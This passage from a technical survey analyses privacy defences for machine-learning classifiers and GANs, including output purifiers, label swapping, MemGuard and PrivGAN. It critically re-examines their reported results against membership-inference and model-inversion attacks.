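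It also matters whether the attacker in these experiments trained on purified vectors, since an inversion model fitted to ordinary vectors might fail only because the format had changed, as happened with truncated vectors in the original inversion work. In the 2020 threat model the attacker sees only the modified scores, which implies training on them. Yang, Wang and colleagues say they trained a separate inversion model for each classifier, with or without a defence. The reported errors are therefore not just the result of training the attacker on undefended outputs, though the attacker kept one standard architecture.

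### A discriminator that never sees a member

For membership inference, the opponent is a discriminator $I$. It receives a vector and a label, and estimates the probability that the vector came straight from the classifier rather than through the purifier. Its objective is

$$\max_I \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log I(F(x)) + \log(1 - I(G(F(x))))\bigr],$$

and $G$ minimizes $L_1(G) + \beta \log(1 - I(G(F(x))))$. To defend against both attacks, the defender adds the two games together:

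$$\min_G \max_{H}\max_{I} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_1(G) - \lambda \mathcal{R}(x, H(G(F(x)))) + \beta\bigl(\log I(F(x)) + \log(1 - I(G(F(x))))\bigr)\bigr].$$

All records $x$ in this training come from the reference set, so $I$ compares non-members' original vectors with non-members' rewritten vectors. Unlike the discriminator in adversarial regularization, $I$ is never trained on members, and its objective has no membership term.

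By the same argument as for generative adversarial networks, $G$ fools the best possible $I$ when the rewritten vectors of non-members have the same distribution as the originals. A purifier that returned every vector unchanged would meet this condition and make the distance term zero, but it would protect nobody. The narrow layer, the label term and the limited training data keep $G$ away from this solution. Any protection for members depends on how $G$ happens to treat vectors of a kind it did not train on.

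The results for reference sets of different sizes provide some evidence for this. On Purchase100, an attacker who knew about the purifier was right 54.4% of the time when the reference set had 5,000 records, 52.8% with 20,000 and 54.2% with 60,000. Yang, Shao and colleagues suggest that with too much data the purifier learns to copy vectors accurately and so restores the differences between members and non-members. The changes are small, but the defence may get worse as the purifier gets better at its training task, which would mean that the training objective only loosely matches the defence's purpose.

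### Whether fitting to one attack helps against the other

Yang, Shao and colleagues trained $G$ alone, with each opponent separately, and with both together. The membership inference figures below come from the attack network that Nasr and colleagues designed. The attacker knows half of the training set and trains directly on the defended outputs.

| Defence | Inversion error, FaceScrub530 | Inversion error, CIFAR-10 | Membership attack, Purchase100 | Membership attack, FaceScrub530 | Membership attack, CIFAR-10 |
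|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0114 | 1.4357 | 70.4% | 69.3% | 56.0% |
| $G$ alone | 0.0443 | 1.4785 | 67.4% | about 65% | 53.9% |
| $G$ and $H$ | 0.0448 | 1.4941 | 58.9% | 65.1% | 53.2% |
| $G$ and $I$ | 0.0446 | 1.4785 | 58.4% | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| $G$, $H$ and $I$ | 0.0448 | 1.4940 | 58.1% | 58.1% | about 51% |

On FaceScrub530 the inversion error roughly quadruples, but $G$ alone accounts for nearly all of the rise. Training against the inversion model adds 0.0005 to an increase of 0.0329. On CIFAR-10 it adds more, about a quarter of the total. Training against the discriminator $I$ barely changes the inversion error on either dataset.

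Training against the inversion model cut the membership attack on Purchase100 from 67.4% to 58.9%, nearly as much as training against the discriminator did. On FaceScrub530 it did not reduce the membership attack, while training against the discriminator lowered it by about seven points. In the Purchase100 comparison, the label term had no weight in the run with $G$ alone but was switched on in the runs with an opponent, so it may account for some of the 8.5-point drop.

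Yang, Shao and colleagues conclude that membership inference and model inversion are related, so defending against one helps against the other. They attribute the shared benefit to the purifier making the vectors less scattered, which fits the table's inversion results well. But this benefit comes mostly from the autoencoder. What each opponent adds against its own attack transfers poorly to the other, except possibly on Purchase100.

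The later paper casts further doubt on what $H$ contributes. Yang, Wang and colleagues report the same undefended figures and add a defence that returns only the predicted label. Its inversion error was 0.0420 on FaceScrub530 and 1.4414 on CIFAR-10, both lower than the errors for $G$ alone in the table. An attacker facing the 2020 purifier could keep only the top class, which is almost always unchanged, and do about as well as against the label-only defence. The label-only error is therefore a rough ceiling on the protection the purifier can give. All the extra error from training against $H$ on these datasets lies above that ceiling and reflects a weak attack. For faces, most of the protection is still real, but the defender would get roughly the same by returning labels alone. For CIFAR-10, only about a tenth of the reported increase in error would remain against this attacker.

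This may also be why the design of $H$ mattered so little. The inversion error on FaceScrub530 stayed between 0.0448 and 0.0463 when $H$ had one layer removed or added. That experiment changed the defender's opponent but not the attacker's model, so it could not show how the purifier would fare against an attacker with a different network.

The purifier reduced classification accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in all these runs. On Purchase100 it also brought the membership attack close to the gap attack's 57.9%, so the rewritten scores gave that attack network almost no information beyond the label. On FaceScrub530 the attack network did worse than the gap attack, which scored 61.3%. Yang, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the network having too little training data. When they let the attacker know 80% of the members, the network reached 63%.

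An attacker might not need so many. On FaceScrub530, with the purifier in place, the largest gap between the members' and non-members' distributions of the true class's probability was 0.264. If that is a gap between cumulative curves, the share of members above some threshold exceeds the share of non-members by 26.4 percentage points. An attacker using only that threshold would be right $50 + 26.4/2 = 63.2\%$ of the time. The 58% in the table, which comes from one attack network, would then understate the leakage.

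### An attacker with a purifier of their own

Yang, Shao and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the attacker trains a shadow model, trains a purifier on the defender's own reference set, and fits the attack classifier to the purified vectors. This setup favours the attacker, who would not normally have the reference set.

On Purchase100, the ordinary shadow-model attack had 52.5% accuracy against the purifier trained with $H$, 52.1% against the one trained with $I$ and 51.3% against the one trained with both. The adaptive version, in which the attacker knows about the defence, reached 56.8%, 55.5% and 52.8% respectively. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 4.3 points and were smallest against the jointly trained purifier.

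The attacker with a replica of the joint defence did worse than the gap attack, which only checks whether the predicted label is correct and was right 57.9% of the time in all three cases. The attack classifier in this test receives the confidence vector but not the true class, so it cannot make that check. An attacker who knew the defence well enough to copy it would presumably also know the gap attack and combine the two, so this result probably makes the joint defence look stronger than it is.

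The purifier slightly exposes the people in the reference set, whose data shaped it. Yang, Shao and colleagues ran the membership attack on FaceScrub530 with reference records as the members and got 53.6%.

### The redesign without opponents

Yang, Wang and colleagues redesigned the purifier around three differences between members and non-members. Members' confidence vectors are more peaked, cluster more tightly when an encoder maps them into a smaller space, and more often give the correct label the highest score. A component called the confidence reformer handles the vectors, and another called the label swapper handles the labels.

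The reformer is a conditional variational autoencoder. It compresses the confidence vector and the predicted label into a short code (two numbers for CIFAR-10, 20 for Purchase100, 100 for FaceScrub530), adds Gaussian noise to the code, and reconstructs a vector from it. The noise breaks up the tight clusters of members' codes, and the decoder has learned to turn noisy codes into plausible non-members' vectors. The training loss has the same two terms as the basic 2020 loss, one for staying close to the original vector and one for keeping the label, and training involves no discriminator or inversion model.

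| Dataset | Test accuracy | Attack network trained on known members | Adaptive attack on the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.9% → 95.9% | 56.0% → 51.7% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% → 70.0% | 77.0% → 50.0% | 51.0% |
| Purchase100 | 84.4% → 83.2% | 70.4% → 51.7% | 50.1% |
| Texas100 | 50.9% → 50.9% | 66.4% → 51.3% | 51.2% |
| FaceScrub530 | 77.7% → 77.5% | 69.3% → 51.6% | 50.0% |

These results are much better than the 2020 purifier's, even though the redesign used no auxiliary opponents. On Purchase100 the attack network scores 51.7%, compared with 58.1% against the 2020 version trained with both opponents. The inversion error on FaceScrub530 is 0.0454, slightly higher than the 2020 figure, although the new purifier was not trained against inversion.

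One result fits poorly with the explanation that the reformer makes members look like non-members. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained the reformer on members' vectors instead, the attack network scored 52.3% and the adaptive attack 50.1%, almost the same as before. In the 2020 design, the same change had raised the adaptive attack's score from 52.8% to 56.4%. In the newer version, the compression, the noise and the label swapper seem to provide most of the protection, and the choice of training data seems to matter little.

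### Swapping members' labels

No change to the scores can stop an attacker who uses only labels, as long as members get correct labels more often. The label swapper removes this advantage by giving some members worse answers:

1. The defender computes the swap rate, $p = (a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}})/a_{\text{train}}$, from the classifier's accuracy on training and test records.
2. The defender picks that share of the training set at random and stores the classifier's original confidence vector for each chosen member.
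3. When a query arrives, the swapper looks for a near match between its original vector and the stored ones.
4. If it finds a match, it returns the second most likely label in place of the most likely one.

If every swap turns a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy on members falls to $a_{\text{train}}(1-p)$, which equals $a_{\text{test}}$. On FaceScrub530, the classifier had labelled all members and 77.7% of test images correctly, so $p$ is 22.3%. After swapping, accuracy on members was 77.6% and the gap attack scored 50.0%. The defence chooses in advance which members' labels to swap, so an attacker who repeats a query gets the same label each time.

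More than one in five photographs in the FaceScrub530 training set now permanently get an answer that is normally wrong, because they were used for training. Test accuracy does not measure this harm. In the hospital example, the people affected would be patients whose own records helped to build the model.

The stored vectors are also a partial membership list. Judging by the swap rate, the FaceScrub530 list would hold vectors for about 6,700 of the 30,000 members. The swapper therefore protects members only from attackers outside the system. Anyone who stole the list and the classifier could run a person's record through the classifier and confirm membership by finding the output in the list, without any statistical attack. The list takes up only 13.5 megabytes, but the service has to consult it on every query, so a defender who wanted to delete the training data after training would still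 have to keep this trace of it.

Those attackers may be able to identify swapped members too. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that the swapper accurately recognises altered members on FaceScrub530 when the noise in each pixel is below $10^{-10}$. The smallest change to a pixel in an ordinary eight-bit image is far larger, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could submit a photograph and then a copy with a few pixels changed by one step. If the swapper failed to recognise the copy, the label would switch from the second choice back to the first, which would suggest that the photograph was a swapped member. Looser matching would catch more altered copies, but it would also swap the labels of more non-members.

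### What the boundary attack still finds

The boundary attack estimates how much an input must change before the classifier changes its label, since members tend to need larger changes. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured the attack by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher attack score than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is chance. On FaceScrub530 the purifier lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.619, which is still well above chance. The attack takes a lot of computation, with up to 15,000 evaluations for each of the 1,000 records they tested.

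The swapping may explain this. A tiny alteration to a swapped member is enough to escape the match and change its label, so the attack will rank it as an unlikely member. In a rough calculation where the swapped 22.3% of members drop to the very bottom of the ranking and the others stay where they were, the AUC would be $0.777 \times 0.774 = 0.60$, close to the measured 0.62. In that case the remaining members are about as exposed as they were without the purifier.

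The same calculation makes the better-looking result on CIFAR-100 less reassuring. The AUC fell from 0.667 to 0.498, and the swapper caused nearly all of the drop, since the reformer alone left the AUC at 0.663. (The ablation lists these figures under a transfer attack, a different label-only method, but the main CIFAR-100 results list the same figures under the boundary attack.) With a swap rate of 30%, moving the swapped members to the bottom of the ranking would give an AUC of 0.47. An AUC near 0.5 can therefore occur when members are split between the top and bottom of the ranking, and an attacker who knew about the swapper could look for them at both ends.

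### How closely a defence fits its inversion model

Neither purifier's inversion tests varied the attacker's network. A related defence shows how much this can matter. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the classifier unchanged and alters its confidence vectors, but it aims to spoil the attacker's training. The defender controls the returned vectors, which make up half of the attacker's training data.

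The defender first trains a substitute inversion model on unaltered output vectors and freezes it. The defender then computes the change to this model's weights that would worsen its reconstructions of the private images, and adjusts a small perturbation to each vector until ordinary training on the perturbed vectors would push the weights in the same direction. The perturbation must not change the top class, so classification accuracy stays the same.

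Zhou and colleagues tested this on photographs of 100 people from FaceScrub. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a classifier assigned it to the right person. Both inversion models were stacks of the same kind of convolutional block, and the number of blocks varied:

| Defender's substitute model | Attacker's model has 5 blocks | Attacker's model has 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.3% | 33.7% |
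| 5 blocks | 5.1% | 20.5% |
| 6 blocks | 22.0% | 13.1% |

The defence worked well when the attacker's model matched the substitute. One extra block in the attacker's model quadrupled the success rate, and a mismatch in the other direction also helped the attacker. Differences in the attacker's loss function or auxiliary images hardly mattered. Against a diffusion model, a different kind of image generator, the defence cut the attack's success rate on handwritten digits only from 79.3% to 68.6% at a typical setting. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a completely different architecture could compromise the defence and propose using several substitutes. They also tested adaptive attackers that added noise to the vectors or applied a further normalization, but both did worse than not adapting at all, and so worse than choosing a larger network.

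These experiments also show that pixel error, the purifiers' main measure of success, can miss whether a reconstruction reveals who is in the photograph. Under the defence with a five-block substitute, the reconstruction error was 0.231 for both attackers, yet one recovered the right identity four times as often as the other. The purifier papers also report facial similarity scores from a commercial recognition service, and these fell with the defence in place. But most of their comparisons, including the test of $H$ with different numbers of layers, use pixel error.

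Similar problems have recently appeared in research on another form of model inversion, in which the attacker has the model's weights and uses an image generator to search for a picture that the model confidently assigns to a chosen person. The search produces a typical image of someone in the training data rather than a copy of one submitted photograph. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) finds that defended models often resist this attack because they are overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, which misdirects the search. Making one defended model's outputs less confident raised the attack's accuracy from 24% to 84%.

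Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed only the loss function and learning rate of a standard attack of this kind. The share of successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence on FaceScrub, and from 82.3% to 96.9% against an undefended classifier. Much of the defence's apparent advantage had therefore come from the attack's unsuitable settings. When they scored one set of reconstructions with two face classifiers, one recognised the target in 43% of the images and the other in 90%.

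## Adding noise to outputs to fool a fixed membership classifier

Like the purifier, MemGuard changes the confidence vectors that a trained classifier returns, without changing the classifier itself, but its auxiliary opponent never adapts. In *MemGuard* (2019), Jia, Salem and colleagues trained a membership classifier once, on the target classifier's unmodified outputs, and then froze it. For each query, the defence searches for a small change to the confidence vector that brings the membership classifier's estimated probability of membership to 0.5.

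The altered vector is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Attackers normally make these, for instance to get an image classifier to mislabel a photograph. In membership inference the attacker relies on a classifier, so the defender can use adversarial examples to fool it. Jia and Gong (2019), in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, describe their earlier defence, which alters people's public app ratings in this way to stop a classifier from working out which city they live in.

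### Searching for the smallest noise

Let $s$ be the confidence vector and $g(s)$ the frozen classifier's estimated probability that $s$ belongs to a member. In the main experiments, $g$ is a network with three hidden layers, trained on the confidence vectors of the members and an equal number of non-members.

Pushing $g$ to the wrong answer would be a poor defence, because an attacker who knew about it could simply reverse every guess. Pushing every vector towards the same answer would avoid that problem, but some vectors would need too much noise. Jia and colleagues therefore aim for 0.5. They look for the noise vector $r$ that solves

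$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j (s_j+r_j)=\arg\max_j s_j,\;\; g(s+r)=0.5,\;\; s_j+r_j\ge 0,\;\; \sum_j r_j=0.$$

The distortion $\lVert r\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. A value of 0.4 means that 0.2 of the total probability has moved between classes. The constraints keep the predicted label unchanged, bring $g$ to 0.5, and ensure that the result is a valid probability vector.

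The search works on the logits $z$, the raw scores that the target classifier converts into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to one, so changing the logits by some vector $e$ always gives a valid probability vector. The two remaining constraints become penalties:

$$\lvert h\rvert + c_2\max\bigl(0,\; \max_{j\ne l}(z_j+e_j)-(z_l+e_l)\bigr) + c_3\lVert r\rVert_1.$$

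Here $h$ is the frozen classifier's score before its final sigmoid, which is zero exactly when $g$ is 0.5, and $l$ is the predicted label. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with no noise, $c_2=10$ and $c_3=0.1$.
2. Follow the gradient in small steps until $h$ changes sign with the label intact, or until 300 steps have passed.
3. After a success, save the noise, multiply $c_3$ by ten to penalise distortion more heavily, and search again from zero.
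4. After a failure, return the last noise vector that worked.

Jia and colleagues formally guarantee that the output stays useful, in that the label never changes and the average distortion stays within a set budget. They offer no formal guarantee of privacy, and if the first search fails, the user receives the original vector.

### Deciding whether to add it

The model's owner sets a budget $\epsilon$ for the expected distortion. If the noise for some vector would exceed it, the defence adds that noise only some of the time, with probability

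$$p=\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert r\rVert_1},\,1\right),$$

or never, if the noise brings $g$ no closer to 0.5.

As a made-up example with three classes, suppose the budget is 0.3 and $g = 1/(1+e^{-10(t-0.7)})$, where $t$ is the top probability.

| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) |
| $g$ before noise | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Vector with noise | (0.70, 0.17, 0.13) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
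| $g$ after noise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distortion | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance of adding the noise | 75% | 60% |

The noise makes the member's vector less confident and the non-member's more confident. For the member, the expected value of $g$ is $0.75\times0.50+0.25\times0.88$, or about 0.60. With a budget of 0.4 or more, the defence would always add noise to the member's vector, and the expected value would be 0.50.

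If MemGuard made a new random choice for every query, an attacker could send the same record repeatedly, collect both versions of the vector and use their frequencies to work out which was the original. MemGuard therefore seeds its random number generator with a hash of the coarsened input, so a repeated record always gets the same answer. Tiny edits to the record should not change the answer either.

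With a tight budget, an attacker may be able to tell whether a returned vector is the true one, although Jia and colleagues conclude otherwise. Every altered vector has a $g$ close to 0.5, so an attacker with a good imitation of $g$ can treat any vector with a clearly different value as unaltered. If all members and non-members looked like the two in the table, this attacker would call every vector with a top probability of 0.90 or 0.70 a member, and would be right 70% of the time.

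### Why the noise has to transfer

Because the defender cannot see the attacker's classifier, MemGuard works only if noise that fools the frozen classifier also fools the attacker's, a property known as transferability. Jia and Gong call it "key to the success" of this kind of defence, and suggest strengthening it by using larger noise or by crafting the noise against several classifiers at once. They consider the alternative, defending against the best possible attack, intractable because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of values to protect.

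The three-class example shows how transfer can fail. Both altered vectors have a top probability of 0.70, so $g$ cannot separate them. The second entry is 0.17 for the member and 0.20 for the non-member, so an attack classifier that used it could still tell them apart.

Noise that fools one common attack may also fool others. Gao and colleagues altered images, rather than confidence vectors, to make non-members pass for members, and their alterations fooled a range of attacks. They explain that most of these attacks rely on the probability of the true class or on something that rises with it. But some attacks use less similar information. In the experiments in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), attacks using the top three and the top ten scores tended to catch the same members, while attacks with less similar signals had less overlap in the members they caught. According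 to *TIER* (2026), MemGuard is ineffective against attacks that exploit attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

### The original results

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on Texas100 and two smaller datasets, Location and CH-MNIST. Location contains 5,010 records of the places Foursquare users visited, in 30 classes. CH-MNIST contains 5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, in eight classes. The target classifiers overfitted badly. Their training accuracy was at least 99% on all three datasets, but their test accuracy was 60.3% on Location, 51.6% on Texas100 and 72.0% on CH-MNIST.

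| Attack, without the defence | Location | Texas100 | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained on a shadow model | 73.0% | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| Random forest, trained on a shadow model | 73.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Nasr and colleagues' network, trained on known members | 81.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Neural network with rounded scores | 72.9% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 64.6% | 68.3% | 63.3% |

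A distortion budget of about 0.8 reduced all five attacks on Location to chance. On CH-MNIST, a budget of 0.3 was enough against Nasr and colleagues' network and 0.7 against the others. Song and Mittal report that the original attacks reached at most 50.1% on Location and 50.3% on Texas100 against the defence. The distortion was substantial, since a budget of 0.8 allows the defence to move 40% of the probability in an average vector.

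The noise transferred between the classifiers in these experiments. Defence classifiers with two, three and four hidden layers protected Location about equally well against the shadow-model network. The random forest attack, which combines many decision trees and works quite differently from a neural network, did no better than the other attacks.

Some leakage remained. With a budget of 1, the largest gap between the normalized entropy distributions of members and non-members fell from 0.41 to 0.05 on Texas100 and from 0.30 to 0.06 on CH-MNIST, but only from 0.27 to 0.11 on Location. An attacker who knew where the gap on Location occurred could use it to guess membership correctly about 55% of the time, even though every attack tested had already dropped to chance at a smaller budget.

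Jia and colleagues also report that, for the same average distortion, MemGuard reduced the shadow-model network's accuracy more than L2 regularization, adversarial regularization or differentially private training did. It also outperformed a version that used random noise, so searching for the noise improved the defence. The comparison with the training-time defences is less fair because it measures distortion from the undefended classifier's outputs, so a retrained classifier would be penalised even for correcting one of the original's mistakes.

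### Attackers who knew about the noise

Two of the five attacks were adaptive. In one, the rounding attack, the attacker rounds every score to one decimal place, both when training the attack network and when using it, to try to remove the noise. This can work only if the noise is small. In the example, rounding turns the altered member's vector into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is still far from the original (0.90, 0.07, 0.03).

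The other attack uses adversarial training, a standard way of making a classifier resist adversarial examples. The attacker trains a shadow model, runs MemGuard's search on its confidence vectors, and trains the attack network on both the original and altered vectors. Even without the defence, adversarial training lowered the attack network's accuracy on Location from 73.0% to 64.6%.

Song and Mittal argue that both attackers knew the defender would add noise but not the exact algorithm for generating it. That describes the rounding attack well, but it fits adversarial training less well, since by Jia and colleagues' own description that attacker runs MemGuard's search. The attacker still did not reproduce the whole defence. Its training data paired every original vector with an altered one, instead of reproducing the mixture that MemGuard's random choice would return. Jia and colleagues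 also do not describe the attacker training and freezing a replica of the defender's classifier, then generating noise to fool it. A fully informed attacker would use such a replica and reproduce the random choice on a shadow model, then train the attack on the resulting vectors.

### Varying the attacker's classifier

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Use the Spear as a Shield*, tested transfer more directly, with a similar defence. They also trained a membership classifier once and altered each vector to fool it. But they pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer instead of towards 0.5, and they drew new noise for every query. Nothing in their algorithm forces the label to stay the same, though test accuracy on the shopping data fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. On that data they tried three attack classifiers that differed from the defender's:

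| What they changed | Attack accuracy, undefended → defended |
|---|---|
| Architecture: one plain network instead of three connected parts | 67% → 51% |
| Loss function: squared error instead of cross-entropy | 71% → 51% |
| Non-members from a different distribution | 64% → 53% |

The noise transferred well in all three cases, though slightly less well when the non-members differed. But these attackers had a lot in common with the defender. Their classifiers took the same kind of input as the defender's, and their known members came from the records the defender had used to train the frozen classifier.

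Xue and colleagues also tuned the size of the noise to one particular attack, using the attacker's own network, which a real defender could not do. On the shopping data, they chose the step size that brought their main attack network's score to 50.6%. The network scored 61.7% with steps a quarter smaller and 47.4% with steps a quarter larger.

Xue and colleagues' adaptive tests were less favourable than they suggest. On the shopping data, an attack network with adversarial training was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 76.0% against the undefended network. They count this as a failed attack, but it keeps about half of the advantage over chance. They also count an attack that rounded the scores to three decimals as a failure because it was right only 40.5% of the time. On a balanced set, an attacker who reversed those guesses would be right 59.5% of the time. Jia and colleagues had aimed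 for 0.5 to avoid this. Xue and colleagues tested reversed guesses only for the main attack, where accuracy was already near 50% and reversing made no difference.

### A frozen opponent compared with a jointly trained one

The discriminator in adversarial regularization keeps training as the target classifier changes, so it can learn to detect any new trace that the defence leaves in members' output vectors. MemGuard's membership classifier is frozen after training only on unaltered vectors. Its output of 0.5 is based on how often members and non-members produced such a vector before noise was added, while the best attacker would compare how often they produce it after noise is added. Noise can therefore bring the frozen classifier's output to 0.5 and still leave a pattern that a newly trained membership classifier would detect.

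Freezing the opponent lets the defender protect an existing classifier without retraining it or losing any accuracy, and may remove the need for a reference set of real non-members. On the Location dataset, Jia and colleagues made artificial non-members by keeping each feature of a training record with 90% probability and otherwise redrawing it at random. The defence worked about as well with these as with real non-members. However, each query needs its own search for noise.

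Joint training can also weaken the gap attack, but MemGuard, like the 2020 purifier, leaves it as strong as before. Given the accuracies Jia and colleagues report, the attack would be right 69.8% of the time on Location and 74.2% on Texas100 at any noise budget. Independent re-evaluations later broadly confirmed this.

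## Auxiliary opponents in the training of generative models

A generative model returns new data, such as images or text, instead of a label and a confidence vector. A hospital might publish synthetic scans from such a model to keep the real ones private. The model can still leak membership, because it may memorise its training data. If its images lie unusually close to one particular scan, that scan was probably in the training set. Without confidence vectors, an opponent needs another input, and researchers have tried generated images, a network's internal activations and the training loss.

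### PrivGAN

Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, carried the idea of adversarial regularization over to generative adversarial networks (GANs). Both halves of a GAN can leak. The generator's images may resemble training images, and the discriminator tends to give training images higher scores than other real images. Their method needs no separate reference set:

1. The defender splits the training images at random into $N$ equal parts. The main experiments use two.
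2. Each part $i$ gets its own generator $G_i$ and discriminator $D_i$, and $D_i$ sees real images from that part only.
3. An extra network, the privacy discriminator $D_p$, spends 50 passes through the data learning which part each real image belongs to.
4. The generators and their discriminators train for 100 passes while $D_p$ stays frozen. Each generator tries to fool its own discriminator and to make $D_p$ attribute its images to a different generator.
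5. After that, $D_p$ trains as well, guessing which generator made each synthetic image.

The objective is

$$\min_{G_1,\dots,G_N}\;\max_{D_p}\;\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl\{V(G_i,D_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $V$ is the ordinary GAN objective and $D_p^i$ is the probability that $D_p$ assigns to generator $i$.

Suppose that only the first part of the training data contains a photograph of a man with an eyepatch. If the first generator memorises the photograph, the man will appear in its images but not in the second generator's, and $D_p$ will identify the source of those images. The first generator can fool $D_p$ by leaving him out. It can still produce ordinary faces, because both generators produce them. Each part therefore supplies the non-members for the generators trained on the other parts.

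With the best possible discriminators, the generators' objective becomes, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_i,g_i)+N\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(g_1,\dots,g_N),$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of part $i$ and $g_i$ is the distribution of generator $i$'s images. The first term rewards each generator for matching its own part, and the second penalises differences between generators.

The second term does not penalise memorisation that the generators share. If every generator reproduced the whole training set in the same proportions, $D_p$ could not tell them apart, yet every member would be exposed. With unlimited capacity and a finite training set, this is the best solution once $\lambda$ is large enough to force the generators to produce the same distribution. Each generator has no direct access to the other parts of the training set, which makes this outcome harder to reach,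 but $D_p$ is trained on all the real images and its gradients carry some information about them. Mukherjee and colleagues analyse only the case where a generator memorises its own part, and they offer no formal privacy guarantee.

### What three attacks found

Mukherjee and colleagues trained on 10% of each dataset and ran three attacks. In the first, the attacker ranks all the images by discriminator score and labels the top 10% as members. For privGAN, which has several discriminators, each image's score is the highest that any of them gives it. The second attack measures the total variation distance between the score distributions of members and non-members. An attacker who knew both distributions exactly would be right with probability 0.5 plus half that distance. The third uses only synthetic images. Given one set of members and one set of non-members, the attacker guesses that the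 set closer to 100,000 generated images contains the members.

Each cell gives the result for an ordinary GAN, then for privGAN with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$:

| Dataset | Ranking by score (chance 10%) | Distance between scores | Choosing between sets (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 46.7% → 14.4% → 9.6% | 0.44 → 0.31 → 0.05 | 79% → 71% → 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 52.7% → 19.2% → 9.5% | 0.67 → 0.32 → 0.16 | 75% → 73% → 64% |
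| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 72.4% → 14.8% → 8.6% | 0.76 → 0.24 → 0.26 | 77% → 66% → 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% → 56.8% → 15.4% | 0.91 → 0.37 → 0.24 | 62% → 61% → 52% |

The ranking attack makes privGAN look safer than it is. On the faces with $\lambda=10$, it did worse than guessing, but the distance of 0.26 between members' and non-members' score distributions would let an attacker be right 63% of the time. Ranking only detects members by their high scores, so it misses any other difference. The distance also understates what an attacker with the whole model could learn, because Mukherjee and colleagues computed it for one discriminator at a time. A member from the first part should score better with the first discriminator than with the second, so the difference between the two scores is further evidence of membership.

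The third attack is the closest to what $D_p$ trains against, since both use generated images. But at $\lambda=0.1$ it lost only one or two points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of the three attacks involved training a new attack network.

Image quality fell as $\lambda$ rose, and some classes became over-represented. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the effect by training classifiers on synthetic images and testing them on real ones. On the digits and clothing, classifiers trained on images generated with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ were almost as accurate as those trained on images from an ordinary GAN. The loss of accuracy was larger at $\lambda=10$, which gave the strongest protection in the table. These quality tests used separate models, trained class by class on the full training sets, whereas the attacks targeted models trained on a tenth of the data, which were therefore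 more likely to memorise it.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend publishing only synthetic images where possible, each produced by a randomly chosen generator. A defender who has to release the model should withhold $D_p$, because an attacker could use it to infer membership.

### Comparing training images with held-out images

Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Privacy-preserving GAN*, built an opponent closer to the one in adversarial regularization. Their membership network $M$ reads the activations of the discriminator's third hidden layer, $Q(x)$, and learns to tell training images from a reference set. It also learns to class generated images with the training images:

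$$\max_M\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1-M(Q(x_{\text{ref}})))\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log M(Q(x_{\text{train}}))\bigr]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log M(Q(x_{\text{gen}}))\bigr].$$

The generator and the discriminator both train to fool $M$. In privGAN, by contrast, $D_p$ compares generated images with one another, so it does not directly push the discriminators to treat members and non-members alike.

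At the ideal solution, the training, reference and generated images all produce the same distribution of activations. The discriminator computes its final score from those activations alone, so the score cannot reveal membership either. This protection does not extend to the layers before the third. Ha and colleagues also concede that the result is guaranteed only for the reference images, not for other non-members.

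They trained on 200 images with only 20 for reference, a setting that encourages memorisation. With $\lambda=10$, attacks using the discriminator's score, its internal activations and the distance to the nearest image the generator could produce all fell to about chance. On MNIST, the score attack was right more than 70% of the time against privGAN by the end of training, when privGAN's images were most useful. Each privGAN discriminator sees only a fraction of the training set, which makes overfitting easier, especially with only 200 images in total. Mukherjee and colleagues had about 7,000 MNIST images, so this result does not contradict theirs.

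In another test, Ha and colleagues added a small white square to every training image but to none of the reference images. The square hardly ever appeared in the generated images, so the generator had dropped a feature that was missing from the reference set. They take this as evidence that the method removes features specific to individual samples, but every training image had the square. With 20 reference images, many legitimate features will be missing. When the model reconstructed training photographs of faces, it left out glasses, wrinkles and bandanas. That protects the people who had these features, but a hospital that wanted synthetic scans of rare conditions could lose the cases it most needed.

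### Diffusion models

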